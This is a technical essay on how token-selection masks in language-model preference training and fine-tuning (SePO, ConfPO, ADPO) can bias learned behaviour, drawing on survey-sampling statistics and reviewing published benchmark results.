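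Cut-off sampling is easier to justify for firms than for tokens. A firm with three employees rarely has a large turnover, so its size limits the error from leaving it out. A token's score doesn't limit the error in the same way. For example, a common word that ADPO drops can still have a large gradient where the model assigns it a low probability.

### The missing contributions can be computed

A researcher who drops tokens still has the text and the model, and so can compute what those tokens would have contributed to training, whereas a pollster usually can't find out what the people who refused to answer would have said.

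The forward pass, which computes the probabilities, already processes the dropped tokens because they are context for later ones. Sang and colleagues note that dropping tokens at random positions therefore saves computation mainly in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. One extra backward pass over a batch would give the summed contribution of all its dropped tokens. Yoon and colleagues rejected computing a separate gradient for each token because it needs a backward pass per token. They used the token's probability as a substitute, which takes far less computation.

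Methods that cut a response short are different, because they never process the text after the cut. In one of Sang and colleagues' experiments, cutting responses at random points reduced the time for the forward and backward passes by 29%. Computing the missing contributions for every response would cancel that saving, but computing them for a small sample would not.

### Selection on the preceding text

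Supervised training is supposed to teach the model how often each token follows a given text. Whether a mask distorts what the model learns depends on the information the selection rule uses. Econometricians have studied the same question for models of choice, which use facts such as income and distance to predict, for example, whether a person will travel by bus or car. In a language model, the preceding text takes the place of those facts and the next token is the choice.

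*What Are We Weighting For?* (Solon, Haider and Wooldridge, 2013) gives endogenous sampling as one reason to weight a sample. Sampling is endogenous when a person's chance of being in the sample depends on the outcome, even among people with the same values of the explanatory variables. If the chance depends only on those variables and the model has the right form, unweighted estimates still approach the true values as the sample grows.

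The reason is simple to show for tokens. Let $h$ be the preceding text, $q(v \mid h)$ the share of cases in which token $v$ follows it in the data, and $p(v, h)$ the inclusion probability of $v$ in that position. Among the kept tokens, the share of $v$ is

$$q_{\text{kept}}(v \mid h) = \frac{q(v \mid h)\, p(v, h)}{\sum_u q(u \mid h)\, p(u, h)}.$$

If the rule depends only on the preceding text, $p$ is the same for every possible next token and cancels out. For example, if "Probably" follows a question about a mushroom in 70% of cases in the data and "Yes" in 30%, the kept tokens have the same proportions.

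Selection by entropy is a rule of this kind. The threshold depends on the whole batch, but one token hardly affects it. In reinforcement learning, where the model writes the responses, the same cancellation means the mask doesn't favour any of the tokens the model could have written at a kept position.

The dropped positions are riskier. Suppose a model in supervised training gives "safe" a probability of 0.99 after "This mushroom is", but the data continue with "safe" only half the time. If a single alternative has the remaining probability, the entropy is about 0.06 nats, so an entropy rule would normally drop the position. The model is confidently wrong there, and no loss term directly corrects it.

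Training at other positions may still improve or worsen the prediction at a dropped position, because all positions share the same parameters. The econometric result also assumes that the model can fit every case at once. A model that can't will fit the kept positions better at the expense of the dropped ones, much as a straight line fitted to one part of a curve can miss the rest.

### Selection on the token itself

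If the rule depends on the token, $p$ differs between possible next tokens and no longer cancels. Econometricians call the equivalent survey design choice-based sampling, because it selects people by what they chose. It is often cheap, since people who make the same choice tend to be in the same place. In the school poll at the bus stop, for example, 73% of the expected sample came by bus, compared with 40% of all pupils.

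Manski and Lerman's *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (1977) developed a correction for such samples. It multiplies each person's term by the population share of that person's choice divided by its sample share. In the school poll, the weights are 0.55 for bus riders and 2.2 for walkers, and the weighted average is the true 22 minutes. Wooldridge's *Inverse probability weighted M-estimators for sample selection, attrition, and stratification* extends weighting to many other forms of nonrandom selection. But the documentation of choicer, a software package for choice models, lists common support among the conditions for Manski and Lerman's correction. In practice, this means every option must appear in the sample. If the interviewer had met no walkers, their weight would have been 0.6 divided by zero.

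Without weights, a model trained on the kept tokens learns the wrong odds. For two possible next tokens A and B,

$$\log\frac{q_{\text{kept}}(A \mid h)}{q_{\text{kept}}(B \mid h)} = \log\frac{q(A \mid h)}{q(B \mid h)} + \log\frac{p(A, h)}{p(B, h)}.$$

If A and B are equally common but the rule keeps A with probability 0.05 and B with probability 0.2, the model will learn to write A 20% of the time and B 80%. If the rule never keeps A, the model will learn never to write it in that context. For example, if supervised training dropped every end-of-response marker, the loss at other positions would keep lowering the marker's probability and no term in the loss would raise it.

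Many rules use the model's own probabilities, so the inclusion probabilities change as the model learns. Suppose that the data continue a certain text with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. We use plain supervised fine-tuning, but train on a token only while the model gives it a probability below 0.5. Let $a$ be the model's probability of A, with $a = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that the model has a single adjustable number $z$. With learning rate $\eta$, training on an A raises $z$ by $\eta(1-a)$, and training on a B lowers it by $\eta a$. The average push on $z$, in units of $\eta$, is then:

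| Model's probability of A | Push with all tokens | Token that the rule keeps | Push with the mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | +0.60 | A | +0.63 |
| 0.45 | +0.45 | A | +0.50 |
| 0.60 | +0.30 | B | −0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | B | −0.09 |

With all tokens, the push is $0.9 - a$, which is zero when the model matches the data. With the mask, the push is upwards when $a$ is below 0.5 and downwards when it is above, so the model settles near 50/50. At a learning rate of 0.1, it oscillates between about 0.49 and 0.51. Even a model that starts at the correct value of 0.9 drifts down to this range.

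The formula for the kept shares explains why the model settles near 0.5. Once settled, the model gives A a probability just above 0.5 about 90% of the time, and the rule then keeps only B. The other 10% of the time, the probability is just below 0.5 and the rule keeps only A. The rule therefore keeps about 10% of the As and 90% of the Bs, which leaves equal numbers of each because A is nine times as common. The outcome would be the same if the data contained 60% A or 99% A. If A were a cautious opening and B a blunt one, the model would open cautiously half the time, whatever the proportion in the data.

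A rule that prefers expected tokens exaggerates whatever the model already favoured, instead of pulling it towards an even split as a preference for surprising tokens does. Selective Token Masking keeps only tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.4 before training. If the model starts with A at 0.7, this rule drops every B, and long enough training on this text alone would push A towards 100%. If the model starts with A at 0.3, the rule drops every A, and the model would move towards always writing B, even though A appears in 90% of the data.

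These examples illustrate a principle and don't predict how ConfPO behaves. ConfPO also keeps improbable tokens, but its loss compares chosen with rejected responses, and its threshold isn't fixed at 0.5. In real training, most texts also appear only a few times, so the model's predictions for any one text rarely converge.

### Selection on the preference label

SePO also uses the preference label: it keeps high-scoring tokens in chosen responses and low-scoring tokens in rejected ones. This can make a difference appear where there is none. Suppose the pupils of two schools have the same distribution of test scores, a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The top 30% of one school will average about 117, and the bottom 30% of the other about 83.

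Some tokens will have extreme scores because of scoring errors. Suppose a token's score is the sum of a true signal and an error, both following a bell curve with the same spread. Then, for tokens in the top 30%, on average half of the amount by which their scores exceed the mean is error. SePO doesn't use the size of the scores after selection, so errors only affect which tokens are chosen. If the errors are random, some unimportant tokens will be selected in place of important ones, but a given word's score is as likely to be too high as too low.

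Systematic errors are more serious. Suppose that "certainly" appears 100 times in chosen responses and 100 times in rejected ones, because raters don't care about it. If training uses every token and all pushes are equally strong, the 100 pushes up and 100 pushes down roughly cancel. Now suppose that the oracle overrates the word, so SePO keeps it 60 times in chosen responses and only 5 times in rejected ones. The model gets 55 more pushes up than down, and becomes more likely to use the word even though raters were indifferent to it.

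In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the trained model's performance depended heavily on the quality of the scores. The smallest oracles gave most tokens similar scores, but SePO keeps 30% of the tokens however little their scores differ. A 6.9-billion-parameter model's win rate was about 9 percentage points lower with the smallest oracle than with the largest. Oracles trained on too little data did more damage. When the oracle was trained on less than 40% of the preference data, the smallest chat model ended up worse than before preference training. For the two larger chat models, the thresholds were 50% and 70%.

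By contrast, when Yoon and colleagues kept random tokens instead of improbable ones, training kept most of its benefit. One model's win rate, adjusted for response length, rose from 4.8% before preference training to 23.3% with random tokens and 27.1% with all tokens. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and losses, but it suggests that choosing tokens with a poor oracle can be worse than choosing them at random, as we would expect if the oracle's errors were systematic.

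Training the larger model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can also degrade the scores. LoRA, which many researchers use to save memory, freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. In *ARCA*, Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues that this keeps the model so close to its reference that the log-ratios of individual tokens shrink towards zero. Rescaling them can then make a few tokens look decisive when the differences are tiny. The argument concerns token weights in reinforcement learning, but a rule that always keeps a fixed share of tokens would have the same problem if its scores came from two nearly identical models.

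Using the label can also protect good phrases in rejected responses. Yang and colleagues found some support for this in their smallest chat model. Raising the share of tokens kept in rejected responses from 10% to 90% lowered the win rate at four of the five shares they tried for chosen responses.

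## How can dropping tokens favour some values over others?

A mask can strengthen one value and weaken another, because different tokens contribute to each. For each value, the bias depends on how many tokens the rule drops and how much their contributions differ from those of the kept tokens.

### The gap between kept and dropped tokens

Let $g_t$ be the contribution of token $t$ to the update. Let $u$ be a value direction, a direction in parameter space along which the model shows more of a given value, such as caution. The projection

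$$z_t = g_t \cdot u$$

measures how far the token moves the model in that direction. Training on a token with a positive $z_t$ strengthens the value, and training on one with a negative $z_t$ weakens it. For a small training step these effects add up, so the average of $z_t$ over all response tokens, $\bar z$, measures how hard the full-token update pushes on the value.

If the rule keeps a share $f$ of the tokens, then

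$$\bar z = f\,\bar z_{\text{kept}} + (1-f)\,\bar z_{\text{dropped}}.$$

Subtracting this from the kept mean gives the bias:

$$\bar z_{\text{kept}} - \bar z = (1-f)\,(\bar z_{\text{kept}} - \bar z_{\text{dropped}}).$$

Survey researchers use the same formula to measure the error caused by people who don't answer. In the school poll at the bus stop, the 110 pupils in the expected sample take 31.8 minutes on average and the other 890 take 20.8. The formula gives 0.89 × 11.0 = 9.8 minutes, which is the gap between 31.8 and the true average of 22.

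A mask therefore causes no bias for a value, even if it drops 80% of tokens, when the kept and dropped tokens have the same average effect on that value. If those averages differ a lot, dropping only 10% can cause a large bias.

### An example with three values

Suppose that a response has 100 tokens and the rule keeps 30 of them. All numbers in this table are invented:

| Value | Kept mean | Dropped mean | Full mean | Bias | Share of total push in kept tokens |
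| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | +0.70 | 100% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.24 | −0.14 | 12.5% |
| C | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.11 | −0.21 | −27% |

Training on all tokens pushes on A and B about equally hard, in a ratio of 1.25 to 1, but the mask raises that ratio to 10 to 1. The mask also reverses the sign of the update to C. If C were caution, its positive contributions might come from hedges scattered among the dropped tokens, while the kept tokens were mostly firm verdicts that pushed slightly the other way. Masking would then make the model less cautious, even though training on all tokens would make it more cautious.

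As the last column shows, the mask keeps all of A's total push but only one-eighth of B's, so it multiplies the ratio of A to B by eight. In general, the mask favours values expressed in a few high-scoring tokens over values spread thinly across many.

A value that is spread thinly across tokens can weaken relative to others even if its own average has no bias. Suppose a fourth value gets a push of 0.24 from every token. Its mean over the kept tokens is also 0.24, but the ratio of A to this value rises from 1.25 to about 4.2 because the mask has increased A's average.

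Concentration helps a value only if its tokens score highly. If the rule had dropped the tokens that express A, the masked update would not have trained A at all. It would take measurements to find out which real values are expressed in high-scoring tokens.

### How a weak correlation becomes a large bias

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, wrote the bias as a product of three factors. Let $R_t$ be 1 for a kept token and 0 for a dropped one. Then

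$$\bar z_{\text{kept}} - \bar z = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \text{sd}(z).$$

- $\rho$ is the correlation between $R_t$ and $z_t$ across all tokens. Meng calls it the data defect correlation.
- The square root depends only on the kept share and falls as that share rises.
- $\text{sd}(z)$ is the standard deviation of the contributions across all tokens.

To derive this, start with the covariance of $R_t$ and $z_t$, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

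$$\text{Cov}(R, z) = f\,\bar z_{\text{kept}} - f\,\bar z.$$

The bias is the covariance divided by $f$. The covariance equals $\rho$ times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R_t$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Substituting these into the bias gives Meng's formula. The formula is exact for any selection rule because it only rearranges the definition of the bias.

Suppose that the contributions to each of the three values have a standard deviation of 1. The correlations are then 0.46 for A, −0.09 for B and −0.14 for C. A correlation of −0.14 is weak by most standards, but it reverses the push on C because the average push, 0.11, is small compared with the standard deviation. Any correlation below about −0.07 would reverse it. Dropping tokens therefore most easily reverses the push on values that training strengthens only slightly on average.

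The square root is 2.0 for entropy selection, which keeps 20% of tokens, and about 0.8 for ADPO, which keeps about 60%. If the correlation and spread were the same for both, entropy selection would have about two and a half times as much bias as ADPO.

The correlation is different for every value, so it makes little sense to call a mask biased or unbiased without naming the value. Meng likewise points out that a survey dataset can be very good for one purpose and useless for another.

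It is also hard to guess the correlation from the selection rule. Yoon and colleagues' method, ConfPO, favours tokens with large gradients, but a large gradient can push a value up, push it down, or barely change it if the gradient is almost perpendicular to the value's direction. If a value's large contributions are mostly positive, ConfPO will probably exaggerate the push on it. If they are split evenly between positive and negative, they will roughly cancel.

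### Why more data doesn't reduce the bias

The number of tokens doesn't appear in Meng's formula. Doubling the training data with the same mask leaves the kept share unchanged and shouldn't shrink the correlation or the spread.

With random selection, the correlation is zero on average, and its typical size shrinks as the data grow. For a random sample from $N$ tokens, the typical size is $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, which is about 0.1 for 100 tokens and 0.001 for a million. A rule that favours certain kinds of token will have about the same correlation in both cases.

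Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. If half the electorate supports Trump and 1% of voters respond, that correlation means about 0.95% of supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. A sample of 2.3 million people would then put Trump's support at 47.5%. The usual formula would give a margin of error below 0.1 percentage points, but the sample would be only about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

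We can do the same calculation for tokens. The size of the equally accurate random sample is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

For value C, even if the mask kept 30 million of 100 million tokens, their average push would be no closer to the full-token average than that of about 23 tokens chosen at random.

Over many training steps, a constant bias grows faster than random error. Random errors in separate steps partly cancel, so after 10,000 steps their total is only about 100 times the typical error in one step, while the total bias is 10,000 times the bias in one step.

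Keeping a larger share of the tokens can help, but the share has to be very high. At the same correlation, the square root in Meng's formula falls from 1.5 when 30% of tokens are kept to 0.33 at 90% and 0.10 at 99%. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, says that a poll of 99% of the population has almost no error even if its selection was somewhat biased, but that even a slight bias is very hard to overcome with a smaller share.

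### When there is no bias

A mask does not bias training toward or away from a value if a token's selection is unrelated to how much the token contributes to that value. This can happen by chance for one value, but only random selection, with every token equally likely to be kept, ensures it on average for every value at once.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, examined random selection in reinforcement learning on maths problems. If each of $T$ tokens has the same inclusion probability $p$, they show that the expected squared distance between the average gradient of the kept tokens and that of all tokens is approximately

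$$\frac{1-p}{pT}\,\overline V,$$

where $\overline V$ is the average squared length of a single token's gradient. Because $T$ is in the denominator, four times as many tokens halve the typical distance. They point out that the derivation doesn't apply when a token's inclusion probability depends on its properties.

They also measured gradients during training, comparing random 20% subsets of tokens with the 20% that had the lowest attention entropy and the 20% that had the highest. Attention entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text at a given token. They compared the gradients' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two gradients that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

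Gradients from random subsets of tokens stayed closest to the full-token gradient. Those from low-entropy tokens started at a cosine similarity of about 0.7 and drifted lower, while those from high-entropy tokens had a period of low similarity midway through training. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the update moves the model about as far perpendicular to the full-token direction as along it. The perpendicular movement could change a value such as caution, but these experiments only covered mathematical reasoning.

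A mask can also change the size of the update without changing the balance between values. If the dropped tokens contribute zero on average to every value, each kept mean is the full mean divided by $f$, the fraction of tokens kept. Every push then grows by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same.

Saini and colleagues come close to claiming this when they argue for dropping common words, since the pushes on a word that is equally common in chosen and rejected responses might roughly cancel. They scored how unevenly each vocabulary entry occurs in chosen and rejected responses, from 0 if it is equally common in both to 1 if it appears in only one. With one tokenizer, the frequent entries averaged 0.015, while random sets of entries that covered the same number of tokens averaged 0.075.

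Part of this difference is an artefact, because an entry that occurs only once always scores 1. But the frequent words were also less informative when Saini and colleagues checked on separate pairs whether a word still appeared more often on the same side.

Even when the counts are equal, the effects may not cancel. The gradient for "can" after "This mushroom" differs from the gradient for "can" after "You", so one may affect caution more than the other.

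### How a mask reweights whole pairs in DPO

The bias formula assumes that dropping some tokens leaves the contributions of the others unchanged. This isn't true in DPO, because the mask also changes the pair's weight $\sigma(-m)$, as in the mushroom example.

Saini and colleagues split the full margin into a part $k$ from the kept tokens and a part $h$ from the dropped ones. For one pair, masking changes the update from

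$$\sigma(-k-h)\,\nabla_\theta(k+h) \quad \text{to} \quad \sigma(-k)\,\nabla_\theta k.$$

The weight rises if $h$ is positive and falls if $h$ is negative.

Within one pair, the new weight multiplies every kept contribution by the same number, so it doesn't change the balance between the values that the kept tokens strengthen. But it can change the balance between pairs. Suppose that one pair mainly teaches caution and another mainly teaches honesty, with these invented margins:

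| Pair | Kept margin $k$ | Dropped margin $h$ | Weight with all tokens | Weight with the mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caution | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Honesty | 0.5 | +1.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

With all tokens included, the caution pair has a margin of −1, so the model still ranks it the wrong way round. DPO therefore gives it about six times the weight of the honesty pair. The mask drops the tokens that account for this difference, so both pairs get the same weight. Training then puts less weight on caution, which the model hasn't learned yet, and more on honesty, which it has mostly learned.

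This effect is absent at the start of training, when all log-ratios are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5 with or without the mask. The masked and unmasked weights diverge as the model changes. Saini and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ in their main experiments. At that setting, a dropped margin of 1.5 requires the log-ratios of the dropped tokens to differ by 150 in total between the two responses, so the effect on most pairs may be much smaller than in the table.

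The mask can also keep a pair's weight too high. Suppose raters preferred a response because of words that the rule drops. If the kept tokens hardly distinguish the two responses, $k$ may stay near zero and the weight near 0.5. Training will then keep adjusting the probabilities of tokens that had little to do with the raters' choice. If the rule drops every token in both responses, the pair has no direct effect on training.

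### Dividing by the number of kept tokens

Like Yang and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues divide by the number of kept tokens. The table below shows the example with three values with and without this correction:

| Value | All tokens, divided by 100 | Kept tokens, divided by 100 | Kept tokens, divided by 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.1 |

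Dividing by 30 makes the masked update 3.3 times as large, but the push on A is still ten times as strong as the push on B, and C still has the wrong sign. A smaller learning rate would offset the larger update but would not correct the balance between values.

When a rule keeps 20% of tokens, dividing the loss by the number of kept tokens instead of all tokens makes the gradient five times as large. Li and colleagues trained models on such subsets both ways. Training on tokens with low attention entropy was stable with either denominator. Training on tokens with high attention entropy was weak when they divided by all tokens, and erratic when they divided by the kept ones, with sudden jumps in gradient size and response length. This difference is a little surprising because their optimiser, AdamW, scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, which should cancel most of a constant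 factor.

Dividing by the number of kept tokens can change the direction of the update if the share of tokens kept varies between responses. ConfPO might keep 30% of one response and 60% of another of the same length. Each kept token in the first response then gets twice the weight of one in the second, before any difference in pair weights. If the first response expresses caution and the second expresses warmth, the division favours caution over warmth.

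Masking can also change which training settings work best. Yoon and colleagues found that ConfPO generally needed a smaller $\beta$ and a larger target margin than the same method without a mask. This may be because the log-probabilities of improbable tokens are larger in magnitude and vary more, so their averages also vary more between responses. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning both settings separately for masked and full-token training.

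### How the bias changes during training

Even when the mask is fixed, its bias changes during training, because the tokens' contributions to the gradient change as the model learns. Li and colleagues divided the tokens of each response into ten groups by attention entropy and measured how much each group contributed in the direction of the full-token gradient. The high-entropy groups often contributed strongly in the early and middle stages of training, while the other groups contributed more at other stages. No single group was a good substitute for all the tokens throughout training.

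If the rule recomputes its scores, the selection also changes. The share of tokens ConfPO keeps rises from about 40% to between 45% and 49%, which would reduce the bias by 10–17% if the correlation and spread stayed the same.

A change in the correlation could matter more. As the model learns to open an answer with "Probably", the word may become more probable than the average token in the response, and ConfPO then drops it. Training continues on words to which the model still assigns low probability, so a value that gained early may lose its advantage later. SePO's scores are fixed, so its selection can't change in this way.

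This adjustment may not produce the same result as full-token training. In the earlier example with a fixed threshold of 0.5, the model settled near an even split whatever the proportions in the data. A changing bias is also harder to detect. If the bias for caution were +0.2 in the first half of training and −0.2 in the second, the two would nearly cancel out, but a researcher who checked only once would find a clear bias in one direction.

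## Does training on selected tokens give a worse model or a better one?

On the usual benchmarks, models trained on well-chosen tokens do about as well as models trained on all tokens, and sometimes slightly better. Badly chosen tokens can stop a model from learning at all. But most of these results are averages, and selecting tokens can leave an average unchanged while making the model better at some things and worse at others.

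### SePO against full-token methods

Yang and colleagues trained five chat models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. They compared SePO, which kept 30% of the tokens, with four methods that use every token, including DPO and SimPO (simple preference optimization). SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and scores a response by the average log-probability of its tokens. It is the closest comparison because its loss has almost the same form as SePO's.

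They used three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard has 500 harder ones. On both, a language model acts as the judge and compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4. The win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled win rate that corrects for this. On MT-Bench, the judge grades answers to 80 questions on a scale up to 10.

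| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled: DPO / SimPO / SePO | Arena-Hard: DPO / SimPO / SePO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TinyLLaMA 1.1B | 2.0 / 1.3 / 3.6 | 2.2 / 2.6 / 4.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 5.7 / 5.8 / 7.1 | 5.7 / 5.2 / 6.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 12.8 / 11.8 / 14.3 | 10.2 / 8.0 / 10.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 7.8 / 13.6 / 14.4 | 8.5 / 9.6 / 10.3 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 13.7 / 16.4 / 17.5 | 13.5 / 14.7 / 15.5 |

SePO came first in every row, even counting the two methods not shown. Its lead over the best full-token method was 0.5 to 1.5 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 to 1.0 on Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard has 500 questions, so one point is five questions, and a win rate near 10% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Any single lead could therefore be luck. All ten are less likely to be, although they aren't independent, since the models share training data and test questions. Without the length correction, SimPO beat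 SePO on two of the five models.

It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from dropping tokens. When Yang and colleagues varied the share of tokens kept, keeping more than half made little difference to the 7-billion-parameter model, so some of its lead over SimPO may come from other details of the loss.

On MT-Bench, SePO was the best method in 70% of the comparisons on writing, role play and general questions, but in only 40% of those on maths and coding. Yang and colleagues suggest that proofs and programs need a continuous chain of logic, which training on scattered tokens breaks. Their maths scores support this, since SePO was best on only one of the five models. In coding, it was best on three and tied for first on a fourth, which doesn't fit the explanation. Both patterns are tentative, because each subject had only about ten questions.

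The mask may also have preserved some abilities. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model scored 7.9 on general questions before preference training. Its score fell to 6.3 with DPO and 6.4 with SimPO, but only to 7.5 with SePO.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter chat model on HH-RLHF, an early preference dataset with lower-quality responses. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard was 12.0% before training. All four full-token methods made the model worse. DPO lowered the win rate to 10.6% and SimPO lowered it to 11.4%. SePO raised it to 13.6%, and also raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 8.4% to 8.8%.

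The oracle may have found the useful tokens in poor data, or training on fewer tokens may have changed the model less, which helps when the data are bad. The second explanation accounts for a smaller drop in performance but not a gain, so the Arena-Hard result favours the first. Training on a random 30% of tokens would have tested this directly, but the comparison doesn't include it.

### A rerun with newer models

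Saini and colleagues included SePO among the competitors when they tested ADPO, their method of dropping common words. They used two newer models and had each one generate its own training responses, which a reward model then ranked. SePO's lead over DPO was much smaller than in the original experiments:

| Model and benchmark | DPO | SePO | ADPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | 49.7 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
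| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 52.1 | 52.3 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | 50.4 | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 34.9 | 35.1 | 36.5 |

SePO led DPO by 0.2 to 0.9 points, but each score has a reported uncertainty of about 0.7. On MT-Bench, it was slightly behind DPO with one model and slightly ahead with the other. The rerun doesn't show that SePO fails, because researchers often put less effort into tuning a rival's method than their own, and responses that a model writes itself may contain fewer tokens worth dropping. Still, a reader who knows both studies should expect a gain of at most about one point on models like these.

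### Improbable tokens against random ones

The experiments with ConfPO separate two questions that the SePO results leave mixed together: how much a model loses from training on fewer tokens, and how much it gains from choosing them well. Yoon and colleagues added their mask to SimPO, retrained SimPO without a mask for comparison, and ran a control that kept the same share of tokens but picked them at random. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

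| Starting model | Before | All tokens (SimPO) | Random tokens | Improbable tokens (ConfPO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Base 7B | 4.8 | 27.1 | 23.3 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3-Base 8B | 6.9 | 27.0 | 24.0 | 28.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 24.4 | 37.0 | not run | 39.1 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 33.1 | 48.8 | not run | 49.1 |

Dropping more than half of the tokens at random lowered scores by three or four points, so the models kept about 84% of the improvement from training on all tokens. Choosing improbable tokens instead of random ones added 5.6 points for Mistral-Base and 4.3 for Llama-3-Base, slightly more than the loss from random dropping. The net gain over SimPO was 0.3 to 2.1 points and was smallest for the strongest model.

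Yoon and colleagues also trained on only the other half of the tokens, those to which the model already gave a high probability. The win rate didn't improve and sometimes fell, even though the training loss went down and the model learned to tell chosen from rejected responses by these tokens almost as reliably as by the improbable ones. A good fit to the tokens a mask keeps is therefore no evidence that the mask kept the right ones.

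The experiment measured how often a judge preferred the answers overall. If the judge gave little weight to deference, a model could become more or less deferential without changing that number. The result therefore doesn't show that probable tokens carry no values.

On Llama-3-Base, ConfPO raised the win rate without length control by 7.0 points, from 25.7% to 32.7%, but raised the length-controlled rate by only 1.3 points. Most likely, the mask had the side effect of making the model's answers longer, and the judge rewarded this. On Mistral-Base the two gains were closer, at 3.3 and 1.8 points, so the same rule may have changed the style of one model more than that of the other.

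The mask seemed to help more with DPO than with SimPO. The length-controlled rate rose from 18.1% to 23.3% for Mistral-Base and from 25.4% to 29.4% for Llama-3-Base. But for DPO, Yoon and colleagues compared their own runs with other researchers' published models, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gain.

They also examined over-optimisation, in which optimising the training objective moves a model so far from its starting point that its answers get worse. They trained many versions with different settings and plotted each model's win rate against its KL divergence from the original model. At the same divergence, the ConfPO models generally had higher win rates. This fits the idea that the mask avoids pointless changes, but KL divergence measures only how much a model has changed, so two models with the same divergence may have changed in different ways.

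### How much preference is in common words?

Before training anything, Saini and colleagues tested whether the common words they wanted to drop matter to raters. They took response pairs from HH-RLHF with human labels and edited the responses in several ways. PairRM, an existing reward model that compares two responses, then picked a winner in each pair:

| What the reward model reads | Agreement with human labels |
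| --- | --- |
| The full responses | 67.8% |
| The responses without frequent tokens | 61.4% |
| The responses with as many tokens deleted at random | 56.7% |
| Only the frequent tokens | 51.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. A list of commas and articles is therefore almost useless for predicting which response people prefer, and deleting these tokens does less harm than deleting the same number at random.

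Saini and colleagues warn against reading the drop from 67.8% to 61.4% as the share of preference information in common words, because the edited text is also shorter and less coherent, and a reward model trained on normal prose may misjudge it. The test also differs from the mask, which leaves the common words in the text.

The agreement rate is too coarse a test of values. Suppose the word "can" matters to raters in the 2% of pairs that concern dangerous requests, because it distinguishes "you can" from "you should not". Even if deleting it turned all of those judgements from right to wrong, overall agreement would fall by only two percentage points.

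Models trained with ADPO beat those trained with DPO by 1.3 to 3.1 points on the two win-rate benchmarks. Saini and colleagues then tried masks on Llama-3-8B that dropped 50 other vocabulary entries. On AlpacaEval, dropping random entries gave 50.2%, dropping entries of medium frequency gave 49.7%, and dropping rare ones gave 49.6%. DPO scored 50.4% and ADPO 53.1%. They conclude that only the frequent entries are worth dropping.

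These controls are weaker than they look because the 50 most frequent entries make up 36% of all tokens, whereas 50 random ones make up almost none. Saini and colleagues calculated that, for the Qwen tokenizer, a random selection needed about 20,900 entries on average to cover as many tokens as the 52 most frequent entries. The random mask in the training experiment therefore probably dropped well under 1% of tokens, and the run was nearly a repeat of DPO. We still don't know how ADPO compares with a mask that drops 36% of tokens at random.

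The runs with random and rare entries differ from plain DPO by 0.2 and 0.9 points, which gives a rough idea of how much scores vary when the training hardly changes. ADPO's gain of 2.6 points on this benchmark is well outside that range, while SePO's lead of 0.3 points is within it. However, ADPO's gain is fragile, because masking about 100 entries left the model worse than DPO.

Saini and colleagues compared the gradients for chosen and rejected responses to look for a cause of the gain. When the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that makes the chosen response more likely tends to make the rejected one more likely too. Leaving out the common words made the gradients less alike at every checkpoint they measured. They present this as a possible explanation and don't claim to have proved it.

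### Reinforcement learning on a fifth of the tokens

Li and colleagues, whose gradient measurements appeared in the previous section, also trained Qwen3-8B-Base on different selections of tokens. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on maths problems whose answers a program can check. Every masked run kept the same share of tokens, 20% of each response.

In a first set of runs on part of the data, training on a random 20% of tokens gave an accuracy of 42.60%, compared with 43.55% for training on all tokens. Li and colleagues report this as 97.8% of the full score. The share of the improvement is lower, because the model could already solve some problems before training. If it had started at 30% accuracy, for example, training on the random 20% would still have recovered 93% of the gain.

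The gradients explain why random tokens work so well. With $p$, $T$ and $\overline V$ as in the previous section and $g$ for the average gradient over all tokens, the expected cosine similarity between the random subset's gradient and $g$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{1-p}{pT}\cdot\dfrac{\overline V}{\lVert g\rVert^2}}}.$$

Suppose that $\overline V$ is 1,000 times as large as $\lVert g\rVert^2$ and that $p$ is 0.2. The similarity is then 0.45 with 1,000 tokens and 0.98 with 100,000. Training batches are large, so a random fifth of the tokens gives nearly the same direction as the whole batch. In the measurements, the similarity also changed least during training for the random subsets.

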